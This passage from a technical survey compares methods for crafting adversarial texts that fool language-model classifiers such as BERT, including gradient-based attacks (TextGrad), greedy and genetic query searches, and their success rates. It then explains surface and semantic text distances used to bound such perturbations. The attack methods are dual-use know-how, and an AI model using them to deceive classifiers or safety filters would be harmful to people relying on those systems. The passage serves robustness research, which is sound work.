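At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one token, and the random numbers determine which. The model receives something close to a real text, while the formula stays smooth enough to have a gradient. Guo and colleagues also add penalties for unlikely wording and for changes in meaning. Some of the texts they draw at the end don't fool the model, so they keep drawing until one does or they reach a limit.

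The gradient-based attack cut the accuracy of a BERT news classifier from 95.1% to 3.5%, while BERT-Attack, a strong method that uses no gradients, cut it to 10.6%. On film reviews, the gradient-based attack cut accuracy from 93.0% to 1.8%. But it is slow because it adjusts a probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

Hou and colleagues built TextGrad to bring PGD to text at a lower cost. A language model first proposes a limited set of replacements for each position. The search then adjusts two sets of probabilities: z̃ᵢ, the chance of changing position i, and ũᵢⱼ, the chance of using replacement j there. The z̃ᵢ may add up to at most k, the number of changes allowed, and the ũᵢⱼ at each position must add up to 1. Each round has three steps:

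- Draw 20 real texts according to the current probabilities.
- Calculate the gradient of the attack loss for each text and average the results, which gives g₁ for z̃ and g₂ for ũ.
- Update z̃ ← Π₁(z̃ − η₁g₁) and ũ ← Π₂(ũ − η₂g₂), where η₁ and η₂ are step sizes and the projections restore the limits on the sums.

The signs are negative because this loss falls to zero when the attack succeeds. The projection works as it does in the image attack, but on probabilities instead of pixels. Because the model runs only on real texts, the search cannot end on a blend that matches no real text.

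### Searching without gradients

All these methods need the model's weights. A tester who can see only the outputs has to search by running the model on candidate texts, and most attacks on text classifiers work this way.

A greedy search first measures how much each word matters, for instance by deleting it and recording the change in the model's score. It then takes the words in order of importance, tries the allowed replacements for each, and keeps the best. With 20 words and 50 replacements for each, changing three words takes 20 + 3 × 50 = 170 runs of the model, while trying every combination of three changes would take more than 142 million.

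Greedy search can miss pairs of swaps that work only together. To find them, genetic search keeps a population of altered texts, changes some at random, combines parts of others, and carries the most damaging ones into the next round. This takes many more runs of the model. The search is even harder when the model returns only a label, because the tester cannot see whether a swap has brought the text closer to making the model fail. *LBA* (2026) notes that genetic search in this setting needs many queries and easily gets stuck. Other label-only methods still use a gradient, but they estimate it in the embedding space from the model's answers because they cannot calculate it directly.

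Lei and colleagues proved that, for two kinds of text classifier, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the score of a chosen wrong label. One is a simplified convolutional network that reads separate groups of words, and the other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit. The bound holds because the highest score the tester can reach by changing only the words in a set S is submodular, meaning that adding a word to S never raises this score more than adding it to a smaller set contained in S. Practical classifiers fit neither description, so for them the result is only a reason to expect that greedy search often works.

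Their own attack combines the two approaches. It uses the size of the gradient at each word to pick up to five important positions, then runs the model on combinations of replacements at those positions. They compared it with a purely greedy search and with a search that relied on the linear approximation, allowing each to change 20% of the words.

| Texts | Greedy | Linear approximation | Gradient picks positions, model tests swaps |
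|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

The combined method succeeded most often and took about a quarter of the time of greedy search. The linear approximation did worst on all three datasets, although it used the same gradient. The classifier was a small convolutional network, but all three attacks chose from the same replacement words, so the design isolates the search method well.

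Guo and colleagues showed that gradients can also help against a model whose weights are hidden. They optimised their probabilities on GPT-2, then tried the resulting texts on a separate BERT classifier. On film reviews this took 116 queries on average, not counting the work done on GPT-2, and cut accuracy to 8.5%. TextFooler, a greedy attack that replaces words with near-synonyms, took 1,134 queries and cut accuracy to 13.6%.

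### Comparisons on the same classifiers

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with earlier methods on BERT classifiers, allowing the attacks to change up to 25% of each text. BAE-R is a greedy attack that gets its replacements from a language model, and BBA is another query-based search. The plain greedy search in the table chose from the same replacements as TextGrad.

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success on film reviews | Success on news | Seconds per film review |
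|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | no | 82.8% | 59.4% | 1.03 |
| BAE-R | no | 86.6% | 68.0% | 1.15 |
| BBA | no | 86.0% | 74.7% | 9.41 |
| Greedy | no | 87.8% | 60.4% | not given |
| HotFlip | yes | 56.1% | 49.3% | not given |
| Guo and colleagues | yes | 85.7% | 70.3% | 11.44 |
| TextGrad | yes | 93.5% | 74.5% | 3.65 |

TextGrad is best compared with the greedy search, because both chose from the same set of replacements. TextGrad did better by about 6 percentage points on film reviews and 14 on news, although BBA matched it on news without using gradients. HotFlip, which does use gradients, came last on both, so access to gradients doesn't by itself give an attack an advantage.

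The limit on how many words could be changed affected success rates more than the choice among the better methods. On film reviews, TextGrad succeeded 32% of the time when it could change 5% of the words and 94% when it could change 25%. These figures count every change of label as a success, and with up to a quarter of the words replaced, some of those successes were probably false alarms.

Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to a model's training data, gives another way to compare vectors with real texts. Hou and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on embeddings altered by PGD and another on texts altered by TextGrad, then attacked both with BERT-Attack, which had not been used in training either one. The classifier trained on altered embeddings kept 12.5% accuracy, no better than the 12.6% of an ordinary classifier, while the one trained on altered texts kept 27.6%.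 However, the latter's accuracy on clean reviews fell from 93.1% to 80.4%. Ebrahimi and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference with an attack that flips letters. Training on altered embeddings lowered the attack's success rate from 98% to 87%, and training on texts with flipped letters lowered it to 69%.

### How well gradients predict the effect of a swap

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) directly measured how well the gradient ranks token swaps. The paper searched for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, an open language model. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal vectors that responds to a pattern in the text, such as the token "syn" and its variants. For 50 features, the paper took texts from earlier searches and tried swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens that the gradient ranked highest.

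Within this group, swaps near the top of the ranking were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, higher-ranked swaps were more likely to help. The gradient also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. It is therefore an informative but very noisy guide to which swaps will help.

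The linear approximation can be much more accurate for changes other than swaps. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) shrank the internal vector of one token at one layer by a chosen fraction and measured the effect on the probability of the model's answer. The median effect was within about 10% of the linear prediction. The test covered eight solutions to maths problems, one small model, and only the quarter of cases with the largest effects. Shrinking a vector moves it in a straight line towards zero, whereas a swap replaces it with a different vector, so this accuracy does not carry over to swaps.

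Gradients also seem fairly good at showing which words matter, which is simpler than choosing replacements. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used them to find the unimportant words in a text. Across 12 combinations of dataset and classifier, these words had an average overlap of 0.86 with those found by an oracle method. This fits the success of Lei and colleagues' attack, which used gradients only to choose positions.

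### Gradient-guided and gradient-free search since 2025

Cardoso and colleagues compared complete search methods on 486 features. One used gradients to shortlist swaps, then ran the model on a sample of them. Another used no gradients and built each text from left to right, using tokens to which the model assigned high probability. The gradient-guided search found the stronger text for 56% of the features. It did better on features from the model's early layers and slightly worse on those from the late layers. A hybrid, which started without gradients and then mixed both kinds of swap, beat the gradient-guided search on 70% of features and the gradient-free search on 84%. The hybrid also kept several groups of texts separate to preserve variety, so combining the two methods may not account for the whole gain.

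The results of gradient-guided search also depend partly on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated the search from the same starting text, the results typically differed by a fifth of the strongest activation known for the feature. A comparison based on a single run per method could therefore rank either method first.

How a search uses gradients can matter more than whether it uses them. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) tried to recover random texts of up to 10 tokens from a small language model's next-token probabilities. Their relaxation method, which blends tokens, recovered 79.5% of the texts exactly. A direct embedding search recovered 24.6%, a search that took its gradients at the nearest real tokens recovered 14.1%, and a search based on HotFlip's scores recovered 11.8%. Without its other features, such as periodic restarts and a steady pull of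 the adjustable numbers towards zero, the relaxation recovered only 23.4%, about the same as the embedding search, so blending tokens alone does not explain its lead.

These tasks differ from attacks on classifiers, where gradient-free search already succeeds most of the time. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) reports a 98% success rate on film reviews. Its improved word selection cut average queries from 425 to 362, while the share of the text changed rose from about 8% to 10%. Gradients can add little to that success rate, though they could still reduce the number of queries or words changed.

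Gradients are still useful for ranking candidate swaps if the tester then runs the model on a shortlist. *CamoDocs* (2026), a study of attacks on models that look up documents, still scores swaps as HotFlip does because scoring them exactly would take one run for every token in the vocabulary. Cardoso and colleagues' results suggest making the shortlist long, because helpful swaps are spread widely through the ranking, and adding some candidates from a language model to include helpful swaps that the gradient ranks too low.

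## How can the distance between two strings be measured?

The attacks compared above could change only a limited amount of the text, usually measured as a share of the words. The share of words changed is one of about ten commonly used surface distances. Most count either the edits that separate two texts or the fragments that the texts have in common.

### Counting edits

Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ. "Now" and "not" are at Hamming distance 1. The measure is undefined for sequences of different lengths, and it can be large when one sequence is mostly a shifted copy of the other. "Flaw" and "lawn" both contain "law", but they differ at every position, so their Hamming distance is 4.

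Levenshtein distance allows for shifts because it counts insertions and deletions as well as replacements. "Flaw" becomes "lawn" in two edits: delete the "f" and add an "n". To find the smallest number of edits, a program works up from the beginnings of the two strings. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Then

D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j,

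D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

where c is 0 if the i-th character of the first string equals the j-th character of the second, and 1 otherwise. The three options delete a character, insert one, and keep or replace one. This method, which solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller versions of it, is called dynamic programming. For "good" and "bad", it fills in the following table.

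| | (empty) | b | a | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| o | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 4 | 4 | 4 | **3** |

The bottom right corner of the table gives the distance between the two words. Both words end in "d", so c = 0 and the program copies the 3 diagonally above, which is the distance between "goo" and "ba". One of the shortest sequences of edits replaces "g" with "b" and the first "o" with "a", then deletes the second "o".

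Comparing two texts of 1,000 characters requires a table of a million cells, which a computer fills in a fraction of a second. A tester who only wants to know whether the distance is at most 3 needs to fill in only about 7,000 of those cells, because any route that goes more than three cells from the diagonal gives a distance greater than 3.

Damerau–Levenshtein distance adds a fourth edit, swapping two adjacent characters, so "flim" is at distance 1 from "film" rather than the Levenshtein distance of 2. Many programs use a simpler version that never edits the same stretch of text twice, which breaks the triangle inequality. In this version, "CA" is at distance 1 from "AC" and "AC" is at distance 1 from "ABC", but "CA" is at distance 3 from "ABC". The full version gives 2 for the last pair and is a metric.

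Jaro–Winkler distance comes from work on matching names in census records. Two letters match if they are the same and lie at most ⌊L/2⌋ − 1 positions apart, where L is the length of the longer string. With m matches, of which 2r are out of order, the similarity of strings s and t is

J = (m/|s| + m/|t| + (m − r)/m) / 3,

or 0 if nothing matches. Winkler's version adds 0.1 × ℓ × (1 − J), where ℓ is the number of letters the two strings share at the start, up to four. The distance is 1 minus the result. This bonus suits names, since people seldom mistype the first letters. The distance is not a metric: "it" is 0.30 from "is", and "is" is 0.33 from "as", but "it" is 1 from "as".

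### Counting shared words and fragments

The share of words changed is the number of changed words divided by the number of words in the original. If the two texts differ in length, the share depends on which one is the original. Adding "not" to "the film is good" is one change to a four-word text, or 25%, while removing it is one change to a five-word text, or 20%.

Jaccard distance compares two texts by their sets of n-grams, A and B, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. The distance is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, so it is 0 if the sets are the same and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the n-grams are single words, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" are at distance 0. Longer n-grams capture some of the word order.

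The next three measures come from machine translation, where researchers use them to compare a program's output with a human translation, called the reference. Michel and colleagues used them to compare a text with its perturbed version. All three are similarity scores, so a tester subtracts each score from 1 to get a distance.

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), count how many of the candidate's n-grams also occur in the reference. Each reference n-gram can be used only as often as it occurs there. Without that rule, a candidate that repeated "the" seven times would have a perfect word score against "The cat is on the mat"; with it, the score is 2/7. If pₙ is the resulting share for n-grams of length n, then

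BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP, the brevity penalty, is below 1 for candidates shorter than the reference. Papineni and colleagues designed the score for whole collections of text and warn that it is harsh when any pₙ is zero. In short sentences this happens constantly. For "the film is bad" against "the film is good", the shares are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0, so BLEU is 0. Replacing any word of a four-word sentence has the same effect. Some programs add a small number to avoid the zero, and the choice of that number then has a large influence on the score.

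chrF, which Maja Popović introduced in 2015, uses characters instead of words. It averages over n-grams of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. Precision P is the average share of the candidate's n-grams found in the reference, and recall R is the average share of the reference's n-grams found in the candidate. The score is

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

chrF is usually computed with β = 2, which gives recall more weight than precision. It gives credit for different forms of a word without a dictionary, because forms such as "film" and "films" share most of their character n-grams.

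METEOR does use a dictionary. As Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, describe it, the program pairs up words that are identical, share a stem, or appear as synonyms in the lexical database WordNet. It also pairs phrases from a table of paraphrases, which it compiles from bilingual texts by looking for phrases with the same translation. In English an identical pair counts 1, a synonym 0.8, and a stem or paraphrase 0.6, and content words count three times as much as function words such as "the". From these weighted counts the program calculates precision P and recall R, then

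METEOR = (1 − γ(k/m)^β) × P × R / (αP + (1 − α)R).

Here m is the number of matched words and k is the number of unbroken runs they form, so the first factor penalises changes in word order. For English, α = 0.85, β = 0.2 and γ = 0.6. Denkowski and Lavie set such values to match people's rankings of translations as closely as possible, so METEOR's measure of closeness is partly learned from human judgement.

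### Compressing two texts together

A compression program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. If text y resembles text x, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, turn this into the normalised compression distance:

NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)},

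where C(x) is the compressed size of x, and xy is x followed by y. Suppose x compresses to 1,000 bytes and y to 1,200. If both together take 1,300 bytes, the distance is 300/1,200 = 0.25. If they take 2,200, the compressor has found nothing in common and the distance is 1. Moving a paragraph to another place in a document barely alters this distance, while the Levenshtein distance may run to hundreds of edits.

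Cilibrasi and Vitanyi prove that the distance satisfies the axioms of a metric, up to an error that shrinks as the texts get longer, if the compressor meets four conditions. One is that two copies of a text compressed together take no more space than one. The proof is of little help for a single sentence, because gzip, for example, adds 18 bytes of bookkeeping to every file, more than the 16 characters of "the film is good". *On Normalized Compression Distance and Large Malware* (2015) questions whether real compressors meet the conditions on large files. Gzip, for instance, misses repetitions more than about 32,000 bytes apart. The distance is therefore best suited to texts of a few paragraphs or pages. Yoon and colleagues, for example, used it to choose varied tests from a set of longer prompts.

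In the table below, m and n are the lengths of the two texts.

| Distance | Usual unit | Work | Strict metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamming | character or word | n steps | yes, for equal lengths |
| Levenshtein | character or word | m × n steps | yes |
| Damerau–Levenshtein | character | m × n steps | full version only |
| Jaro–Winkler | character | at most about m × n steps | no, breaks the triangle inequality |
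| Share of words changed | word | n steps if only replacements | only for equal lengths |
| Jaccard | n-gram | about m + n steps | no, different texts can be at 0 |
| 1 − BLEU | word n-gram | about m + n steps | no, depends on order |
| 1 − chrF | character n-gram | about m + n steps | no, depends on order |
| 1 − METEOR | word or phrase | dictionary lookups and a search for the best pairing | no, depends on order |
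| Compression | byte | three compressions | approximately, for long texts |

### The example sentences compared

The next table gives the distance of each variant from "the film is good". For chrF, the original sentence is the reference.

| Change | Sentence | Levenshtein, characters | Levenshtein, words | Hamming, words | Jaccard, words | 1 − chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | the film is goood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
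| Opposite | the film is bad | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| Negation | the film is not good | 4 | 1 | undefined | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Synonym | the movie is good | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.59 |
| Paraphrase | I enjoyed watching it | 18 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.90 |

When distance is counted in characters, the opposite is nearer to the original than the synonym is. The three variants that keep the label are at distances 1, 5 and 18, and the two that reverse it are at 3 and 4, so no radius separates the groups. A ball large enough to include "movie" also includes "bad" and "not good". Counting words doesn't separate the groups either, because four of the five variants are at distance 1. The negation has the smallest Jaccard distance of the five because it keeps every original word.

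The example is not unusual, because a word's spelling has little to do with its meaning. Synonyms are usually many edits apart, while opposites often differ by only a short prefix. For example, "legal" is two edits from "illegal" but four from "lawful".

METEOR is the exception because it uses a dictionary, WordNet. If "the", "is" and "not" count as function words, its formula gives the synonym a score of 0.50, the negation 0.47, and the opposite and the typo 0.32 each. Even an exact copy scores only 0.55 because the sentence is so short. METEOR therefore ranks the synonym nearest by a small margin, but it gives a misspelling of "good" the same score as "bad", because neither matches anything in the original. It is also a borderline surface distance, since WordNet contains information about meaning.

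### Bytes, characters, tokens and words

Levenshtein distance can be computed over any sequence of symbols, so a reported distance is ambiguous unless the tester says whether it counts characters, bytes or words. For example, if the Latin "a" in "bad" is replaced with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same, a reader sees no change, but the distance is one in characters or words and two in bytes. The byte count is higher because UTF-8, the common encoding, stores the Latin letter in one byte and the Cyrillic letter in two.

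The distance also depends on what counts as a character. A computer can store "é" as one symbol or as "e" followed by a separate accent, and these two forms are two edits apart. *Data interference* (2025) describes the standard procedures, called Unicode normalisation, that convert such equivalent forms into one. Normalising both strings before measuring removes this difference, but it does not convert the Cyrillic "a" to the Latin "a".

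A small typo can be a larger change than replacing a whole word when distance is counted in tokens. Tokenizers usually store a common word as one token and break an unfamiliar string into pieces. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", a single token that becomes "ass" and "sembly" when someone types a third "s". The extra letter replaces one token and adds another, so the token distance is 2. In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is one token and the typo "youneg" is two, "you" and "neg". Replacing "young" with "old" would probably change only one token.

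*SuTRA* (2026) measured this effect with Jaccard overlap, the similarity from which Jaccard distance is calculated. It made small changes to 10,000 words in each of three Indian languages and compared the tokenizer's pieces before and after. With byte-pair encoding, the most common method of building a tokenizer, the overlap averaged only 0.39 in Hindi, 0.31 in Marathi and 0.32 in Gujarati.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing random characters caused 4 to 10 times as much edit distance in tokens as deleting random words at the same rate. Part of that gap comes from applying the same rate to characters and words. At a 10% rate, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of containing at least one changed character but only a 10% chance of being deleted. The ratio therefore overstates how much more damage a single typo does than a single missing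 word.

Their results also show why the tokenizer matters. As they deleted more words, the scores of nine sentence-embedding models fell along almost the same curve, with a spread of about 2% of the average. When they replaced characters, the spread was 14%, and models with the same tokenizer differed less than models with different ones. But token distance did not fully account for the effect on a model, since removing a content word disturbed the model's internal representation more than respelling one at the same token distance.

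Token distance depends on the tokenizer, so testers cannot use it to compare models with different tokenizers fairly. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out that a tokenizer built from web pages, where "teh" is a frequent typo, is more likely to have a token for "teh" than one built from edited text. The same typo could then be one token edit for one model and two or more for another.

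Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers. They tested them on questions with changes such as typos and look-alike letters. Two models with unusual tokenizers held up much better than the rest. One reads single bytes, so a typo alters only a byte or two of its input. The other uses TokenMonster, which has a vocabulary of longer pieces but looks ahead in the text before splitting it. Its result shows that models can cope with typos without reading single bytes.

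### Dividing by length

A raw count of edits ignores the length of the text, so a typo counts as much in a novel as in a text message. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi argue for relative distances with an example from genetics. Two genomes that differ in 9,000 places are very different if each has 18,000 letters, but nearly the same if each has 3 billion. For the same reason, testers often divide Levenshtein distance by the length of the longer text, which gives a number from 0 to 1.

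Relative distance can mislead because some parts of a text matter more than others. Adding "not" to the decisive sentence of a 3,000-character contract gives a relative distance of about 0.001, far below the 1/17 ≈ 0.06 for a harmless typo in "the film is good". Limiting the share of words changed causes a similar problem. A 10% limit allows no changes to a four-word review but 50 changed words in a 500-word review, enough to rewrite every sentence that states an opinion. A fixed limit on the number of changed words, however, is too loose for short reviews. A tester can reduce the problem by comparing only texts of similar length or by reporting both the number and the share of words changed.

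Dividing by the longer length also breaks the triangle inequality. The string "ab" is one edit from "aba", and "aba" is one edit from "ba", so each step has a relative distance of 1/3. Going directly from "ab" to "ba" takes two edits in two letters, a relative distance of 1. Proofs that rely on the triangle inequality, including some about certificates, have to use the raw count.

### Where surface distances work well

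For a given unit, Levenshtein distance has one exact value that anyone can reproduce. It needs no trained model, so a model's mistakes and new versions cannot affect it. Checking millions of short candidates against a distance limit takes negligible computation compared with running a language model on them.

The more elaborate scores are reproducible only if researchers report their settings. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) found that differences in how researchers split and clean text often change BLEU by more than the gain reported for a new method. It recommends a shared program, SacreBLEU, that does the splitting itself. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021) found that standardising the punctuation and splitting the text more finely raised BLEU by several points for the same translations.

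Surface distances are best suited to tests of typing errors, because they are defined by the edits that the tester wants to imitate. In 1964 Frederick Damerau reported that more than 80% of the misspellings he studied for a retrieval system came from a single insertion, deletion, replacement or swap. Testing every string within a Damerau–Levenshtein distance of 1 from each word would cover all of those errors. The few variants that are other words, such as "now" for "not", still need a separate check.

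A tester can make the distance reflect real typing more closely by giving edits different weights, such as 0.5 for replacing a character with one on a neighbouring key and 1 for any other replacement. The result may no longer be a metric, depending on the weights. For example, if replacing "a" with "s" has a lower weight than replacing "s" with "a", the distance is not symmetric.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing Robustness Against Character-Level Perturbations for Neural Network Language Models*, specify typing errors without a weighted distance. They use a probability for each position, a density (the share of characters to change) and a list of permitted substitutes for each character. At a density of 0.1, their program changes one of the 16 characters in "the film is good", because it rounds 1.6 down. If the list contains only neighbouring keys, the changes resemble plausible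 typing slips. An empty substitute deletes the character. Swapped letters are harder to specify, because a swap needs two adjacent positions and the program picks one at a time.

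## How can the distance between two meanings be measured?

Surface distances cannot reliably distinguish synonyms from opposites. Semantic distances compare meanings using models trained on large amounts of text. Most turn words or sentences into vectors and measure how far apart the vectors are. Others use a model that takes both texts as input and predicts whether they mean the same thing.

### Distances between word vectors

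The simplest semantic distance compares the embeddings of two words, u and v. It can be the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance ‖u − v‖, or it can use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖),

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. Cosine distance is 1 − cos(u, v), and it depends only on the directions of the vectors.

The earlier toy model used invented two-dimensional vectors, with "good" at (1.0, 2.0), "nice" at (1.3, 2.4) and "bad" at (1.6, 1.2). For "good" and "nice", u · v = 1.3 + 4.8 = 6.1, and the lengths are about 2.24 and 2.73, so the cosine is just under 1. For "good" and "bad", the cosine is 0.89. "Nice" is closer to "good" than "bad" is by both kinds of distance.

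Real word vectors often don't separate opposites this well, because opposites appear in similar contexts, such as "the water is hot" and "the water is cold" (*A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*, 2026). *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) shows that in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, the five nearest neighbours of "east" include "west", and those of "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

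Counter-fitting, their remedy, adjusts existing vectors with the help of lists of synonyms and antonyms. If d is cosine distance and a prime marks an adjusted vector, the method minimises the sum of three penalties:

- For each antonym pair, max(0, 1 − d(u′, w′)), which pushes the two words apart until they are perpendicular.
- For each synonym pair, d(u′, w′), which pulls the two words together.
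- For each pair of words that were close neighbours at the start, max(0, d(u′, w′) − d(u, w)), which keeps them from drifting apart.

The third penalty preserves the information in the original vectors about words on neither list. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Afterwards, the nearest neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly", and the nearest neighbours of "expensive" no longer included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

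The method also corrected some pairs that were on neither list, such as "happiness" and "luck", which had been too close. But "bride" and "groom" stayed too close, as did "dinner" and "breakfast". Each word still has only one vector, even if it has several senses. The antonym list included any two words that are opposites in at least one sense, so the method could push "light" away from both "dark" and "heavy". Counter-fitted vectors are therefore most useful for choosing replacements for single words, and they don't account for the effect of an added "not".

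### Word Mover's Distance

To compare whole texts, a tester has to combine the distances between their words. Kusner, Sun and colleagues (2015), in *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances*, treat this as a transport problem. Each text is a set of words whose weights add up to 1, and the distance is the lowest cost of moving all the weight from the words of one text to the words of the other. If dᵢ is the share of word i in the first text, d′ⱼ is the share of word j in the second, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight moved from i to j, then

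WMD = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ × ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖, with Tᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = dᵢ and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = d′ⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the embeddings of the two words. The two sums ensure that all the weight leaves the first text and that each word of the second receives exactly its share.

As a worked example, we can add two more invented vectors to the toy model, "film" at (3.0, 0.5) and "movie" at (3.0, 0.9). Kusner and colleagues first remove stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"), so "the film is good" is reduced to "film" and "good", each with a weight of 1/2.

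| New sentence | Cheapest moves | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| the film is not good | none, if "not" is a stop word | 0 |
| the movie is good | film → movie: 1/2 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| the movie is nice | film → movie: 1/2 × 0.4; good → nice: 1/2 × 0.5 | 0.45 |
| the film is bad | good → bad: 1/2 × 1.0 | 0.50 |

The synonym is closer than the opposite only because the invented vectors place "bad" far from "good". The negation is at distance zero because "not" is on the stop-word list that Kusner and colleagues used. Keeping "not" makes the distance greater than zero, but word order still makes no difference, as with Jaccard distance on single words.

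Kusner and colleagues used vectors from word2vec, another common source of word embeddings, to compare "The President greets the press in Chicago" with two sentences that share none of its content words. The distance was 1.07 to "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" and 1.63 to "The band gave a concert in Japan". A distance based on shared words would rate the two pairs equally far apart. The distance to the shorter "Obama speaks in Illinois" was 1.30. That sentence has three content words instead of four, so each has a weight of 1/3, and part of that weight has to move to a second, less similar word.

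Later work has questioned how much the word vectors contribute. Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2021), in *Re-evaluating Word Mover's Distance*, found that the original comparison with plain word counts did not adjust the counts for text length. After that adjustment, word counts weighted toward rare words classified documents better than Word Mover's Distance on five of eight datasets. The distances also resembled those from word counts. Sato and colleagues prove that the two are identical if every pair of different words is equally far apart. Real embeddings come fairly close to that condition, since most pairs are nearly perpendicular. Much of the distance therefore reflects how many words changed rather than what they changed to. The tests involved classifying documents by topic or sentiment, so they are only indirect evidence about small perturbations.

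The distance also shrinks as the text gets longer, because replacing one word in a text of n equally weighted words adds at most 1/n of the distance between the two words. In the film review in which "cliché" became "TahitiNut", Gong and colleagues report a Word Mover's Distance of only 0.0317 with 0.5% of the words changed. Another of their altered reviews, in which "but still gives you" became "but not gives you" among other changes, had a distance of 0.3979 with 9.3% changed. Dividing each distance by the share of words changed gives about 6.3 for the first review and 4.3 for the second. The nonsense word was therefore the larger change per word, but the total distance was small because the review was long.

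### One vector for a whole sentence

A sentence encoder is a model that produces sentence embeddings. The tester compares two sentences by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. Because the encoder processes words in order, its embeddings can in principle reflect negation and word order, which Word Mover's Distance misses.

Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, offer two such models, each of which produces 512 numbers per sentence. The simpler one averages the embeddings of the words and of the two-word sequences, then passes the average through a small network. The other is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It computes a vector for each word that also depends on the surrounding words, adds the vectors up and divides by the square root of the sentence length. To compare sentences, Cer and colleagues convert the cosine to an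 angle:

angular distance = arccos(cos(u, v)) / π.

Angular distance separates sentences with similar meanings more than cosine distance does. A cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.05 but an angular distance of 0.10.

BERT can judge the similarity of two sentences if it reads them together, but this is slow because every pair needs its own run. In *Sentence-BERT*, Reimers and Gurevych (2019) report that finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences this way takes about 50 million runs, or 65 hours on their hardware. Their model instead encodes each sentence once, averages BERT's output vectors and compares the averages by cosine, which took about 5 seconds for the same task. This speed matters in a search for adversarial examples, where a tester may have to check thousands of candidates against one original.

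Reimers and Gurevych trained the model on about a million sentence pairs from two datasets. People had labelled each pair as an entailment (the first sentence implies the second), a contradiction or neither. During training, a small classifier predicts the label from the two sentence vectors, u and v, and the list of absolute differences between them, |u − v|. The classifier can learn to recognise a contradiction from any pattern in those numbers, so the training doesn't directly force contradictory sentences to have a low cosine.

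*SimCSE* (Gao, Yao and Chen, 2021) trains directly on the similarities between sentence vectors. Its supervised version pulls the vectors of entailment pairs together and uses contradictions as "hard negatives", examples that the training pushes apart. A second version, which needs no labels, encodes each sentence twice while randomly switching off parts of the network, and learns to match the two resulting vectors to each other rather than to other sentences. This version has no examples of opposites to train on.

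Testers can also buy embeddings as a service. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large, for example, return a vector for any text. Newer encoders still compress each text into one vector, so a single decisive word may have little effect on it. In a plain average of n word vectors, replacing word a with word b moves the result by (e_b − e_a)/n. With the toy vectors, changing "good" to "bad" moves the average by 0.5 in a text of two words but by 0.01 in a text of 100. In a transformer, changing one word also alters the vectors of the others, so the dilution may be less severe, but the many unchanged words in a long text still limit how far the average moves.

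### Matching tokens in context

BERTScore avoids the single vector. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compute a vector for every token in both texts with a model such as BERT, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences. They then pair each token with the most similar token in the other text. With all vectors scaled to length 1, so that the product of two vectors is their cosine, the scores for a reference x and a candidate x̂ are

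R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ · x̂ⱼ,

P = (1/|x̂|) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢ · x̂ⱼ,

F = 2PR / (P + R),

where |x| and |x̂| are the numbers of tokens. As in chrF, R is recall and P is precision.

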